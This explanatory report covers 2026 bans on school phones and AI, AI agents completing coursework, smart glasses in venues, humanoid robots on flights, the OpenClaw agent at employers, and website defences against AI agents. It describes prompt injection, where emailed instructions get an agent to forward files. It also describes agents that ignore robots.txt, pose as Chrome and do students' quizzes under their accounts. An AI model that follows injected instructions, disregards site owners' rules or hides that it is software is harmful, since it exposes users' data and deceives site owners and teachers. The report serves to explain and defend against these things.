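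Two American studies from 2026 also seem to conflict. *Putting cell phones in Yondr pouches might yield an extra week* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that the only large national study so far found an effect on test scores "close to zero", along with more suspensions. It also describes a newer study, published in November, of lockable pouches that keep pupils from using their phones. That study found gains worth about a week or two of extra learning. The two results are closer than they sound, because a week or two is a small part of an American school year of about 36 weeks.

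One of several good reasons for the results to differ is that a ban can only change what a school previously allowed. Prinstein and Evans find that the academic gains came mostly from schools with the loosest earlier policies. If most schools in a state already keep phones out of lessons, a new state law will have a small average effect even if phones are quite harmful.

In the research that Prinstein and Evans reviewed, disciplinary incidents jumped early and then declined, while gains often took a year or two to appear. A researcher who stopped after one year could therefore find the rise in incidents and miss the gains.

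Pupils may also switch from their phones to other screens. Many of the English bans date from before the smartphone, when few pupils had a school laptop to use instead, but American pupils now often have one. Prinstein and Evans found no published study of a phone ban that also systematically blocked entertainment on school devices. They recommend that districts block social media, games and general-purpose AI services on those devices, since a phone ban alone leaves the same material available.

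Phone bans therefore probably help learning a little, but they lead to more suspensions at first. Gains this small are unlikely to have persuaded forty states. School leaders' impressions probably mattered more. In federal data Greenwood cites from 1,490 public schools, more than half of leaders thought phones had hurt academic performance, and nearly three-quarters saw harm to mental health and attention. Meltzer reports that the bans are overwhelmingly popular with teachers, and that many administrators say the bans have changed their schools' culture. Calmer corridors might be worth having even if test scores stay flat, but the effects of bans on pupils' social lives are largely unstudied.

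### The first chatbot bans, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Los Angeles banned it from its schools in December, and New York City blocked it on district devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

These bans did not last long. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was considering a more permissive policy.

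The early bans were easy to impose because a technician only had to add one website to a blocklist. Districts could also drop them easily, because no large organisation of parents was demanding that they stay and they did little to stop cheating on homework, since pupils could open the site on their own phones or at home. District leaders also worried that pupils would leave school unable to use a tool that employers would expect them to know.

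Los Angeles went on to approve a $6.2 million deal in 2023 for a little-known start-up to develop its own chatbot for pupils. A year later, federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors. The episode prompted a parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens, to start a petition in 2026 for an audit of the district's technology contracts, according to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026).

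### The moratoriums of September 2026

New York tried a permissive policy before another ban. In March 2026, the district proposed guidelines that sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories. Mills Rodrigo reports that almost all student use fell into the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused its software purchases over the summer.

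On 2 September Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium. Los Angeles announced its own restrictions the same day, at the first meeting of a committee meant to help the elected school board write an AI policy. School board members on the committee had not expected the announcement, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). Parents who had come to ask for a moratorium edited their speeches at the podium to say thank you instead.

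The two rules differ quite a lot in scope.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in every grade |
| What the rule stops | School software in which pupils use generative AI | Websites and apps that the district's filter classifies as AI tools |
| Where it applies | Schools and contracted programmes | District laptops and tablets, and personal devices while a pupil is signed in to a district profile |
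| Previous position | A draft that left most uses to teachers | Approved tools for pupils aged 13 and over who had completed a lesson on digital citizenship |
| Next step | Recommendations in April 2027 | Recommendations to the board by the end of the 2026–27 school year |

New York's younger pupils make up about two-thirds of its enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may apply to join five pilots, which together can include at most 50,000 pupils. One pilot offers a reading and writing tool for no more than 15 minutes a week. The city prohibits companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade. It also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade (Hidalgo, *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, 2026).

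The moratorium does not cover assistive technology that a pupil's disability plan requires. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that the law obliges the district to provide this technology regardless of its AI policy. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or to decide which pupils move up a year.

Los Angeles cannot stop a pupil from doing schoolwork with AI on a personal device unless the pupil signs in to a district profile, Dale reports. New York's rule likewise cannot restrict AI use on a family's own laptop. How much either ban changes a pupil's use of AI therefore depends partly on what devices the family owns and what it allows.

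Some AI is also hard to remove from the classroom. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that it may be impossible to switch generative AI off for an entire school. Graphics programs, translation tools and Google's search page now include it. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summary above their search results, but a pupil who reads it will still know what it said. Lee expects disputes over products that districts didn't have in mind when they wrote their rules.

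New York City officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs that schools already used, but did not name them, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Eight days before the school year started, it was still unclear how the city would enforce the policy or decide how much AI in a product was acceptable.

School districts have an advantage over bars and gyms because they buy software in bulk. New York's vendors must sign agreements about pupils' data, and the district now plans to review every tool and bar those it does not consider essential to learning. A company that sells reading software to schools can hardly ignore a customer with roughly 900,000 pupils, just as potato farmers could not ignore McCain. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products.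 This is plausible for software made for schools, but less so for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of other users.

### Why the bans came back

Parents were better organised in 2026 than in 2023. Hidalgo, who runs a New York civic-technology group, says they forced the city to change its policy, and that a majority of the City Council had already endorsed a pause. Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

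Phone bans had also made refusing a popular technology seem normal for schools. New York's schools had introduced an all-day phone ban the year before. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), Mamdani thanked the state's governor for "helping pave the way" with her efforts on phones and social media.

The other change was that AI now arrived in schools without anyone there choosing it. In August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot, previously limited to students aged 18 and over, to pupils of all ages in Google Classroom, a platform with more than 150 million users. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, reports that the feature appeared only in districts that had already given students access to Gemini's app or its notebook tool. Google said it had announced the plan in June and that administrators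 could turn Gemini off at any time.

A district that had approved Gemini for its oldest students therefore had to act quickly to keep it from younger children. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". Microsoft, by contrast, keeps its Copilot chatbot off for school pupils until an administrator turns it on, and then allows it only for those aged 13 or over.

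These products change so often that a district's earlier decision stops fitting them, so a school that bans, permits and bans again may be responding sensibly. Denver's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and Wi-Fi because of upcoming features that the district thought could lead to bullying and harmful interactions, according to NewsNation's *Denver Public Schools blocks ChatGPT over safety, data concerns*.

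The evidence on learning did not force the reversal. Walker describes it as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors help pupils and others linking AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. Mamdani said he had seen no studies showing benefits for elementary and middle school pupils, except those sponsored by companies that stood to profit. His moratorium puts the burden of proof on the technology's supporters, whereas the March draft had mostly left it to teachers to find good uses for the technology.

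Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that sweeping bans could take away tools that help pupils with special needs or those learning English. New York's exceptions address part of this objection. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, told Klein that there was a good case for turning off the most troublesome features, but she preferred to let individual schools or communities decide rather than have a single rule for a huge district.

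New York plans to spend the year studying the effects, but it may not learn much. The moratorium covers every pupil up to eighth grade in the city's public schools, so researchers can't compare them with similar pupils in the same system who kept their AI tools. The district's advisers are due to report about seven months after the moratorium began, and the phone studies suggest that effects on learning can take longer than that to appear. City officials also admitted that they had little hard data on how much schools were using AI before the moratorium, Chalkbeat reports.

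The new bans will probably be harder to lift than the old ones. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any rollback, and a coalition in New York already wants a two-year moratorium that includes high schools. The White House is pushing in the other direction by encouraging teachers to use AI in class, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* (2026). But the federal education department said in August that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision, K-12 Dive reports.

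### Agents that log in as the student

A filter on a school laptop can block a chatbot's website, but filters are much less useful to a college whose students work on their own computers and can have an AI agent do the coursework.

Colleges and many schools run their courses on a learning platform, such as Blackboard or Instructure's Canvas, where students read the material, join discussions, take quizzes and submit essays. A student can give an agent access to her account and ask it to finish the week's assignments. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a college, tried this with Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that the AI company Perplexity had made free for students. She reports in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that Comet started on the quizzes right away in a practice account with no real student data.

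The platform's records are not much help to a teacher who suspects that an AI agent answered for a student. They typically show which account opened a page, when, and what it submitted. The agent works under the student's name, as a shopping agent in a customer's browser works under the customer's, so the log cannot show whether the student or the agent answered.

In *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (February 2026), Blackboard said it considers using agents in place of learning unethical, but that neither it nor any other platform could by itself reliably detect an agent, "much less block one". It asked the companies that make agents to attach a cryptographic signature to each request, so that a platform could recognise an agent and tell the college, which would then decide what to allow.

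When a user asked Instructure to stop agents from logging in on behalf of students, the company marked the request "Will not consider", according to Mills. In late 2025, the Modern Language Association, the main American society for scholars of language and literature, called on technology companies to give teachers a way to keep agents out of their courses.

A college can forbid agents in its honour code, and some students will comply. But it has no contract with the agent's maker, and the platform company, which might have more bargaining power, says it can't detect the agents. The makers also differ in how they treat students. Jiang reports that Anthropic bars minors from using Claude and offers its classroom product only to teachers. Blackboard complains that other companies market agents directly to students. Mills suggests that AI companies could instruct their agents not to complete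 work in student accounts. This would need no new technical standard, but it would only work for companies willing to do it.

Many teachers have therefore started changing their assessments. Blackboard suggests that colleges use assignments that draw on local material or personal reflection, and oral defences, in which students explain their work in person. Mills doubts that better assignments are enough. A student who hands the whole course to an agent may never read the assignments, however interesting they are.

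Supervised work is more promising. A teacher who watches students write an essay by hand, with their phones put away, can see who wrote it without relying on the platform, just as an airline employee at the gate can see what has arrived. Schools that already ban phones all day have done part of the preparation.

Supervision is much harder to arrange for students who never come to campus. California's community colleges offered 57% of their courses fully online in 2023, according to a study that Mills cites. Many online students have jobs, children or disabilities that make regular visits difficult. Mills accepts that colleges may need more in-person teaching and supervised exams, but warns that any such requirement will shut some of these students out.

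## Where are businesses turning away AI glasses, robots and agents now?

Pub and cinema staff have no time to watch every customer's eyewear, and in 2026 many venues have introduced rules at the door for smart glasses. Airlines have also set new rules for humanoid robots, as have some technology companies for AI agents on their employees' computers. The venues mainly cite privacy, the airlines battery fires, and the technology companies data security.

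### Smart glasses in restaurants, theatres and clubs

Most of the new rules on glasses are a reaction to one maker, Meta. *UK cinemas consider ban on Meta glasses* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. The wearer takes a picture or video by pressing a button on the frame or speaking a command, and a small light blinks. People tend to notice when someone lifts a phone to film them, but few look closely at a stranger's glasses.

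Several British businesses announced their positions on smart glasses within days of one another in early August 2026, according to PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026). The London restaurateur Jeremy King banned the glasses and said he would allow no invasion of guests' privacy "other than with the eyes we were born with". Soho House, a private members' club that already forbids filming, said it would ask members to take them off.

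Monopoly Events, which runs Comic-Con conventions in Britain, had a more commercial reason, because its conventions depend on famous guests. Some guests had been filmed without their consent and told the company they were reluctant to come back. Talent agencies complained too, according to UC Today's *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports* (2026).

The best-known ban reported that week was at Wetherspoon, a chain of about 800 pubs, which says it has not banned the glasses. Tim Martin, its founder and chairman, said his instinct was to tell customers to turn off the cameras, and PetaPixel reported an outright ban. Wetherspoon then told UC Today that it had no ban and no policy specifically for the glasses. Its existing rule against filming people without permission applies to glasses as it does to phones.

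Nightclubs have the strictest bans. Basement, a techno club in New York, has forbidden photos, video and phone use since it opened in 2019. It now throws out anyone who has smart glasses, even in a bag, and may ban that person permanently, according to Hypebot's *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses to Protect Fan Privacy*. Glasses in a bag can't film anybody, but banning them there too lets a doorman enforce the rule with a bag search. A ban only on wearing them would need someone to patrol a dark dance floor.

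The word "ban" therefore covers quite different rules.

| Venue | What the rule forbids | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Basement, New York | Having smart glasses at all | Eject the owner, with a possible permanent ban |
| Monopoly Events, UK | Wearing recording devices | Ask the wearer to leave |
| ATG Theatres, UK | Wearing the glasses during a show | Ask the wearer to remove them |
| Radar, Denmark | Wearing the glasses | Ask the wearer to put them away |
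| Wetherspoon, UK | Filming people without permission, on any device | Apply the same rule as for phones |
| Burning Man, US | Filming anyone without explicit permission | Let people bring the glasses |

The worry about secret filming has some basis. PetaPixel describes a University of Sydney analysis of 350 public Instagram videos in which male "pick-up artists" approach women. About 60% of the covertly filmed ones showed behaviour that the researchers classed as potential harassment. The researchers chose a genre known for such behaviour, so the figure can't be generalised to most owners of the glasses. A venue can protect its own customers, but these men filmed in public spaces, where its rules don't apply, and most of the behaviour that gave the glasses their reputation seems to happen outside such venues.

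Parvez (2026), in *Some Places Have Already Banned AI Glasses*, wrote in mid-November that the list of places was still growing. It is too early to say whether the rules affect sales. Social Media Today notes that sales of Meta's glasses almost tripled in 2025, but that was before most of these venues adopted their rules.

### The cinemas reuse a rule from 2014

On 20 August 2026 the UK Cinema Association, the industry's trade body, said many cinema operators were introducing policies to "prohibit and/or restrict" camera-equipped glasses because of concerns about privacy and film piracy. It knew of no member that had banned the glasses outright. The Express Tribune's *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026) reports that policies vary by venue.

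The association had already written a rule for Google Glass in 2014, when it was called the Cinema Exhibitors' Association, and the text was still on its website in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Cinemas, schools and ICE are all banning Meta smart glasses*). Phil Clapp was chief executive both times.

The 2014 rule was stricter than the 2026 statement. Cineuropa's *UK cinemas ban Google Glass* reproduces the notice to customers, a request not to enter an auditorium with any wearable device that could record images. Staff would ask a wearer to remove the device and might ask them to leave. The rule applied even when no film was playing, whereas customers only had to put their phones away during the film. The association said the rules differed because it is harder to tell when a wearable device is recording, and it called the approach precautionary.

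American cinemas chose a milder rule a few months later. In October 2014, their trade association and the big film studios' association jointly told audiences to turn off wearable devices and put them away at show time (Mangalindan, 2014). This treats wearables much like phones. The two rules differ little in practice, because a customer in either country who keeps the headset on during the film may have to leave.

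The reason for the British rule still holds in 2026, because it is no easier for an usher to see whether Meta's glasses are recording than it was with Google's. But cinemas now risk losing more customers by refusing them. Google Glass was a £1,000 test version that hardly anyone in Britain owned, so cinemas could ban it without losing customers. Piracy Monitor's *UK Cinema Association warns against ‘Smart Glasses’ piracy and privacy concerns* reprints the association's 2026 statement, which begins with the benefits of smart glasses for people with access needs and promises an approach that "remains relevant and proportionate". The association has in effect kept the old reason and softened the rule. Gyms similarly found camera phones easy to refuse only while few members had one.

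### Meta changes its recording light

Meta has long defended its glasses by pointing to the light that signals recording. A spokesperson told Taaffe-Maguire that smartphones have no such light and that venues should apply their rules consistently. The glasses already disabled the camera when something covered the light, but some owners had found ways around this, and Social Media Today reported that drilling out the light had become a side business.

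In July 2026 Meta updated its second-generation glasses so that the camera shuts off if the device detects that its recording light has been tampered with or destroyed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, reports that the company was also removing Facebook Marketplace listings for tampering services. Quartz (2026) adds that Meta threatened to sue people who run tampering businesses, including those outside its own platforms. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called camera misuse "a cat and mouse game". The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* describes a late-August update that prevents wearers from continuing to film if they hide the light after they start.

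The July change came about a month before the British venues' announcements, so they should not be credited with it. Meta was already under pressure from several directions by then. News broke the same week that New York's state courts would bar recording eyewear, according to *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026). The venues may have influenced the August update, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

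A light that wearers can't defeat would still let a venue such as a restaurant allow the glasses and ban only filming, with staff stepping in when the light blinks. This only works if people notice the light and know what it means. Critics told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some people don't recognise the signal or can't see it well in daylight, and club owners say it is easy to miss in a crowd. Meta rejected a shutter sound, saying that one loud enough for bystanders to hear would be impractical. The change also doesn't affect glasses from other makers, and staff who don't know the brands would have to treat them all alike.

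The Financial Times reported in July that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask the AI about what they had seen. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while these features ran. Neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw footage, according to the report, and the plans could change. But if the light stayed off, a venue that had come to rely on it would have to go back to banning the glasses. Mark McCreary, a lawyer who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, welcomed the anti-tampering feature but said it seemed at odds with the prototype.

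### Humanoid robots on aircraft

A robot called Stewie took the flight that led to Southwest's ban in May 2026. Its owner, Aaron Mehdizadeh, who rents out robots in Dallas, had fitted it with a custom battery pack just under the legal limit, and he maintains that he broke no federal rule. Southwest imposed the ban two days after the flight, according to TechSpot's *United and Delta join growing airline ban on humanoid and animal-like robots*. The airline said the ban was meant to ensure compliance with safety guidelines on lithium-ion batteries. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly round-up from an engineers' society, calls the ban a clarification of Southwest's policy.

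United and Delta had followed by the end of July. American did the same in August through an internal policy for its employees, according to *American Airlines Bans Humanoid Robots, Completing US Big Three Prohibition* (2026). All four airlines refuse the robots in both the cabin and the hold.

A lithium-ion battery can go into thermal runaway, in which heat from one failing cell sets off the next, producing smoke and fire that are hard to stop. American Airlines' policy puts a typical humanoid robot's battery at 800 to 2,500 watt-hours. Cabin crew carry containment bags for burning phones and laptops, but a fire in a battery of that size would be a much bigger problem, especially in a hold the crew can't reach.

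The airlines' rules, however, are based on appearance, not battery size. United defines a humanoid as a machine, driven by AI or remote control, that mimics how a human looks, moves, thinks and speaks. American's policy covers robots that replicate human or animal appearance, movement or behaviour.

Southwest's rule doesn't match the fire risk very well, because whether a machine "thinks" like a human doesn't affect whether it will catch fire. TechSpot says the limit for a device with a single battery is 100 watt-hours. A typical humanoid's battery is at least eight times that, so the robot could not have flown with it anyway. The new wording mainly affects robots whose batteries are legal, such as Stewie. It also bans a robot dog small enough for a carry-on bag, but not a boxy robot of the same size with the same battery.

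The airlines can reasonably answer that gate staff can't measure the capacity of a home-made battery pack and would have to take the owner's word for it. Resemblance to a human is a decent quick test for whether a robot probably has a large and unusual battery. Airlines refused all hoverboards in 2015 for much the same reason.

That argument is weaker for a large manufacturer's robot with the capacity printed on its battery. It also doesn't explain why an airline would refuse a robot whose owner has left the battery at home.

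The airlines are probably worried about more than fire. The report on American's policy also mentions conflicts between passengers over the robots. The policy says that buying a seat does not exempt a robot and that a robot cannot count as emotional support equipment. Neither point has to do with batteries, and both seem meant to answer arguments that staff expected to have at the gate. An airline might reasonably want to avoid those arguments and the resulting delays even if the robots posed no fire risk.

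These rules define the banned robots by their human appearance, so a maker gains nothing by fitting a smaller battery. Hoverboard makers, by contrast, could get back into the market with a safer electrical system. If the airlines are mainly worried about fire, they could later admit humanoids with certified batteries below a stated size. Refusing to do so would suggest that fire isn't their main concern.

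Some airlines are willing to use humanoid robots around aircraft themselves. Japan Airlines is testing them as baggage handlers at Tokyo's Haneda Airport until 2028 to relieve a labor shortage. The airline chooses the robots and decides where they go, so it doesn't have to judge a robot that a customer has brought to the gate.

### OpenClaw on company computers

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. Depending on what the user connects, it can read email, open files, browse the web and run other programs. It became very popular in late January 2026, and employers began banning it within days.

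Naver, Kakao and Karrot, three of South Korea's best-known internet companies, had done so by early February. Naver runs the country's main search engine, Kakao runs its main messaging app, and Karrot is a marketplace for second-hand goods. Kakao's notice covered the company network and work devices.

Wired reported similar rules in the United States that month. An executive at Meta had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Restaurants would soon refuse Meta's own AI glasses. Jason Grad, who runs the start-up Massive, warned his 20 employees about OpenClaw on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. At Valere, a software firm, an employee mentioned OpenClaw on an internal channel on 29 January, and the company's president replied that it was strictly banned.

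The security flaw that people associate with these bans became public only in early February. OpenClaw has a control page that opens in the user's browser. A single click on a specially built link could make that page connect to an attacker's server and send it the secret token that authorises commands. The attacker could then take control of the agent and run programs on the victim's machine. Steinberger had released a fix by the time the details came out.

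So the flaw can't explain the warnings at Massive and Valere, which came earlier, though it may well have influenced the Korean companies. The more basic worry was how much the agent can access. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could get into the firm's cloud services and its clients' data.

An agent that reads email reads text written by strangers. If an attacker emails it instructions, such as an order to forward certain files, the model may follow them as though they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Updating OpenClaw fixed the faulty control page but did not remove this risk, so an employer still had good reason to keep its ban.

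Employers have stronger tools than restaurants for enforcing a ban. One software company's chief executive told Wired that its computers allow only about 15 approved programs and should block everything else automatically. A firm like that has little need for a separate rule about OpenClaw. Most firms give programmers more freedom because they need to install software, and programmers are also the employees most likely to want an agent.

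Some employees used it anyway. Token Security, which sells protection against such software, said in January that staff at 22% of its customers were using OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. The company has an interest in a high figure, and the figure counts a firm with one user the same as a firm where everybody uses it. It also doesn't show how many of those firms had forbidden the software. But it suggests that OpenClaw had reached many workplaces before their managers had made any decision about it.

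Employees were bringing their own AI tools to work before agents arrived. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they did this. Many were probably breaking no rule, since their employers had none. An unapproved agent is more serious than an unapproved chatbot, because a chatbot receives what the employee pastes into it, while an agent may be able to open everything the employee can.

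A ban is also hard to enforce on devices the company doesn't own. An employee who installs OpenClaw on a personal device and connects it to a work email account exposes the company's messages. Grad anticipated this by including work-linked accounts in the warning as well as company hardware.

At least two of the firms soon moved towards supervised use. About a week after its ban, Valere let its research team run OpenClaw on an old computer to look for weaknesses. The team recommended limiting who could give it orders and putting a password on its control panel, and Pistone gave the investigation 60 days. Massive tested the agent on isolated machines in the cloud, then released a product that lets OpenClaw agents use its web-browsing service. The bans gave both firms time to test the agent. Both are small technology companies that could make money from agents, so a bank or a hospital might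 reasonably take much longer to allow them.

### How the bans spread

Airlines seem to have copied one another. Stewie's flight led directly to Southwest's rule, but United and Delta waited more than two months, so they were probably reacting to Southwest at least as much as to the robot. Stewie is a humanoid, yet all four airlines also ban robots that resemble animals, and it's unlikely that each chose that pairing independently.

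Copying a rule saves an airline's lawyers work and lets passengers learn one rule for the four carriers. But any weakness in the first version is copied too. Southwest wrote its rule in two days, and the country's largest airlines now follow its decision to go by appearance.

Trade bodies can spread a rule faster than businesses can by copying each other. The UK Cinema Association represents more than 90% of the country's cinema operators, so one page on its website can give nearly the whole industry wording for a rule, though the association can't make anyone adopt it. Its statement on wearables was a request to customers, and its members' staff had to decide how firmly to apply it. In 2014 Fox News' *UK cinemas clamp down on Google Glass* reported the request as a ban on wearables in members' auditoriums.

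Organizations in different industries coordinated much less. Constantin lists school districts, a US immigration agency, a hacker conference and the arenas of the National Basketball Association (NBA) among the organizations that turned against Meta's glasses within two weeks, and finds that their reasons had almost nothing in common. The conference, DEF CON, banned even prescription versions, according to UC Today. Its attendees know better than most people what a small camera can do, so they had little need to take the idea from a cinema.

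Fear of liability probably also plays a part, although the businesses rarely mention it. If an airline still accepted humanoids after its three main rivals had refused them, it would find it hard to justify that decision after a fire, whereas nobody is likely to sue it for refusing to carry a robot. Pistone's concern about clients' data is the clearest example, since a software firm that leaks a customer's credit card numbers can expect to be held liable. There is less evidence that venues fear liability. When a German advocacy group filed a criminal complaint over smart glasses in August, it named Meta and others involved in selling them, and The Express Tribune's account mentions no restaurant or theatre that had allowed the glasses inside.

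News reports can also make bans look more widespread than they are. On 20 August, nine days after UC Today published Wetherspoon's denial, Constantin still listed a British pub chain among the institutions that had acted against the glasses, and Taaffe-Maguire described an "effective ban" in Wetherspoon's pubs. A landlord who read either article might have put up a sign to follow Wetherspoon, even though the chain had no such rule.

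## How does a website keep AI agents out, and how often does that work?

A website owner sees only a visitor's requests for pages. To keep AI agents out, the owner can use five barriers: a robots.txt file, a filter on the name a visitor gives, network-level blocking, tests of whether the visitor acts like a person, and a login page.

Suppose the owner of a small online garden tool shop wants customers and search engines to visit, but no AI. Three automated visitors arrive. The first is a crawler that collects text for training an AI model and gives its true name with every request. The second is a cloud agent, which runs on its maker's servers and is looking for cheap secateurs for someone who has never used the shop. The third is a browser agent that Maria, a regular customer, has told to reorder her gardening gloves. It works in her Chrome browser, where she is logged in to the shop.

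### The robots.txt file

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994. An entry names a visitor and lists the pages it should not fetch. The shop could, for example, name GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, and disallow every page. A crawler that follows the convention reads the file first, looks for an entry under its own name or one addressed to all visitors, and skips the pages listed there. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that, according to the technical standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

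The garden shop's robots.txt file lists the crawler, which will leave if its maker follows the convention. The two agents will probably continue anyway. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI agents to a test site whose robots.txt disallowed a recommended list of bots, and all six entered the site.

In July 2025, 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025). Instructions about AI are more recent. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind three large collections of text used to train AI models. In April 2023 hardly any of these domains restricted AI crawlers. A year later the restrictions covered more than 5% of the text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains, according to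 *terms.txt* (2026). Terms of service restricted 45% of one collection, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt, so a crawler could follow one and still violate the other.

The newest audit looked at young software companies instead. On 7 October 2026, Mehri and colleagues read the files of a random sample of 600 companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and got usable results for 569. Only 18 disallowed a crawler that collects training data, five disallowed a program that fetches pages at a user's request, and three disallowed an AI search crawler. The researchers have an interest in the subject because they run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but the result is plausible because start-ups want people to find their websites. The audit doesn't show that restrictions have declined since 2024, because Longpre's team studied very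 different sites.

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) gives higher figures. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, examined 11,100 landing pages and found that 12.7% of sites disallowed AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% disallowed all bots. The 27.2% is hard to reconcile with another Zyte count, in which only 1.4% of sites had a blanket rule against fetching anything. Site owners seem more lenient with crawlers that may send them customers. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* counts two refusals for every explicit permission for OpenAI's search crawler, compared with 17 for Bytespider, which collects training data for ByteDance.

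In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt by replacing the file on one busy website at their university with a stricter version every two weeks. They exempted eight search crawlers from the strictest rules. Average compliance was 62% with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% with a limit to one folder, and 26% with a ban from the whole site. Many bots already waited 30 seconds before the rule was introduced, so the request doesn't account for all of the 62%. The table gives the share of requests that complied for some of the bots.

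| Bot | Maker and purpose | 30-second wait | One folder only | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training data | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training data | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, pages that users ask about | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, search | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple, search | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training data | 40% | 0% | 3% |
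| HeadlessChrome | Various, a browser with no visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |

A low score doesn't prove that the company broke the rule, because anyone can send requests under another bot's name, and the researchers found signs that some scrapers do.

These results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT-User obeyed the ban from the whole site in 2025, but by autumn 2026 it had stopped checking robots.txt. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put a unique code on each page of two test sites and asked AI services questions that they could answer only by reading the page. The sites' logs showed that OpenAI's and xAI's programs never requested robots.txt, while Anthropic's had read it within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The test file allowed everything, so the study shows which programs check the file, not which obey a ban, but a program that never reads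 the file can't follow it. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" because a human starts each of these visits.

A robots.txt rule that applies to all bots also turns away well-behaved ones the owner may want, such as web archives and small search engines.

### The name on the request

Every request includes a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the program sending it. A server can refuse requests from any program on a list. This works even on a crawler that ignores robots.txt, as long as the crawler gives its true name. The garden shop can block the crawler this way, and the cloud agent too if it identifies itself. Maria's agent works through Chrome, so its requests are labeled Chrome, just as hers are when she browses the site herself. Blocking Chrome would turn away a large share of the shop's customers.

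Websites cannot easily recognise most agents by name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only seven had both a stable published name and published network addresses, which a site could check against each other. Six used names like Chrome's and connected from home networks or users' own machines. For 21, the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. It relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests, so some agents may behave better or worse than it suggests.

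An agent can have honest reasons to identify itself as Chrome. It may be running inside Chrome, and some sites display properly only for browsers they recognise. But the site's operator still doesn't learn that software is doing the clicking, which was Amazon's complaint when it threatened to sue Perplexity over its Comet browser.

A name filter rarely blocks people who are browsing for themselves. The shop can still lose a sale if it blocks ChatGPT-User, because ChatGPT then can't check the site for someone who asks whether the shop stocks secateurs.

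### Blocking at the network level

Many sites pay a company to stand between them and their visitors. The largest is probably Cloudflare, which 22.7% of websites used in May 2026, according to a figure that Fayolle and colleagues cite. Such a company sees traffic to many sites and keeps lists of addresses that bots use, including some bots that don't identify themselves. It can also tell whether an address belongs to a data centre or a home.

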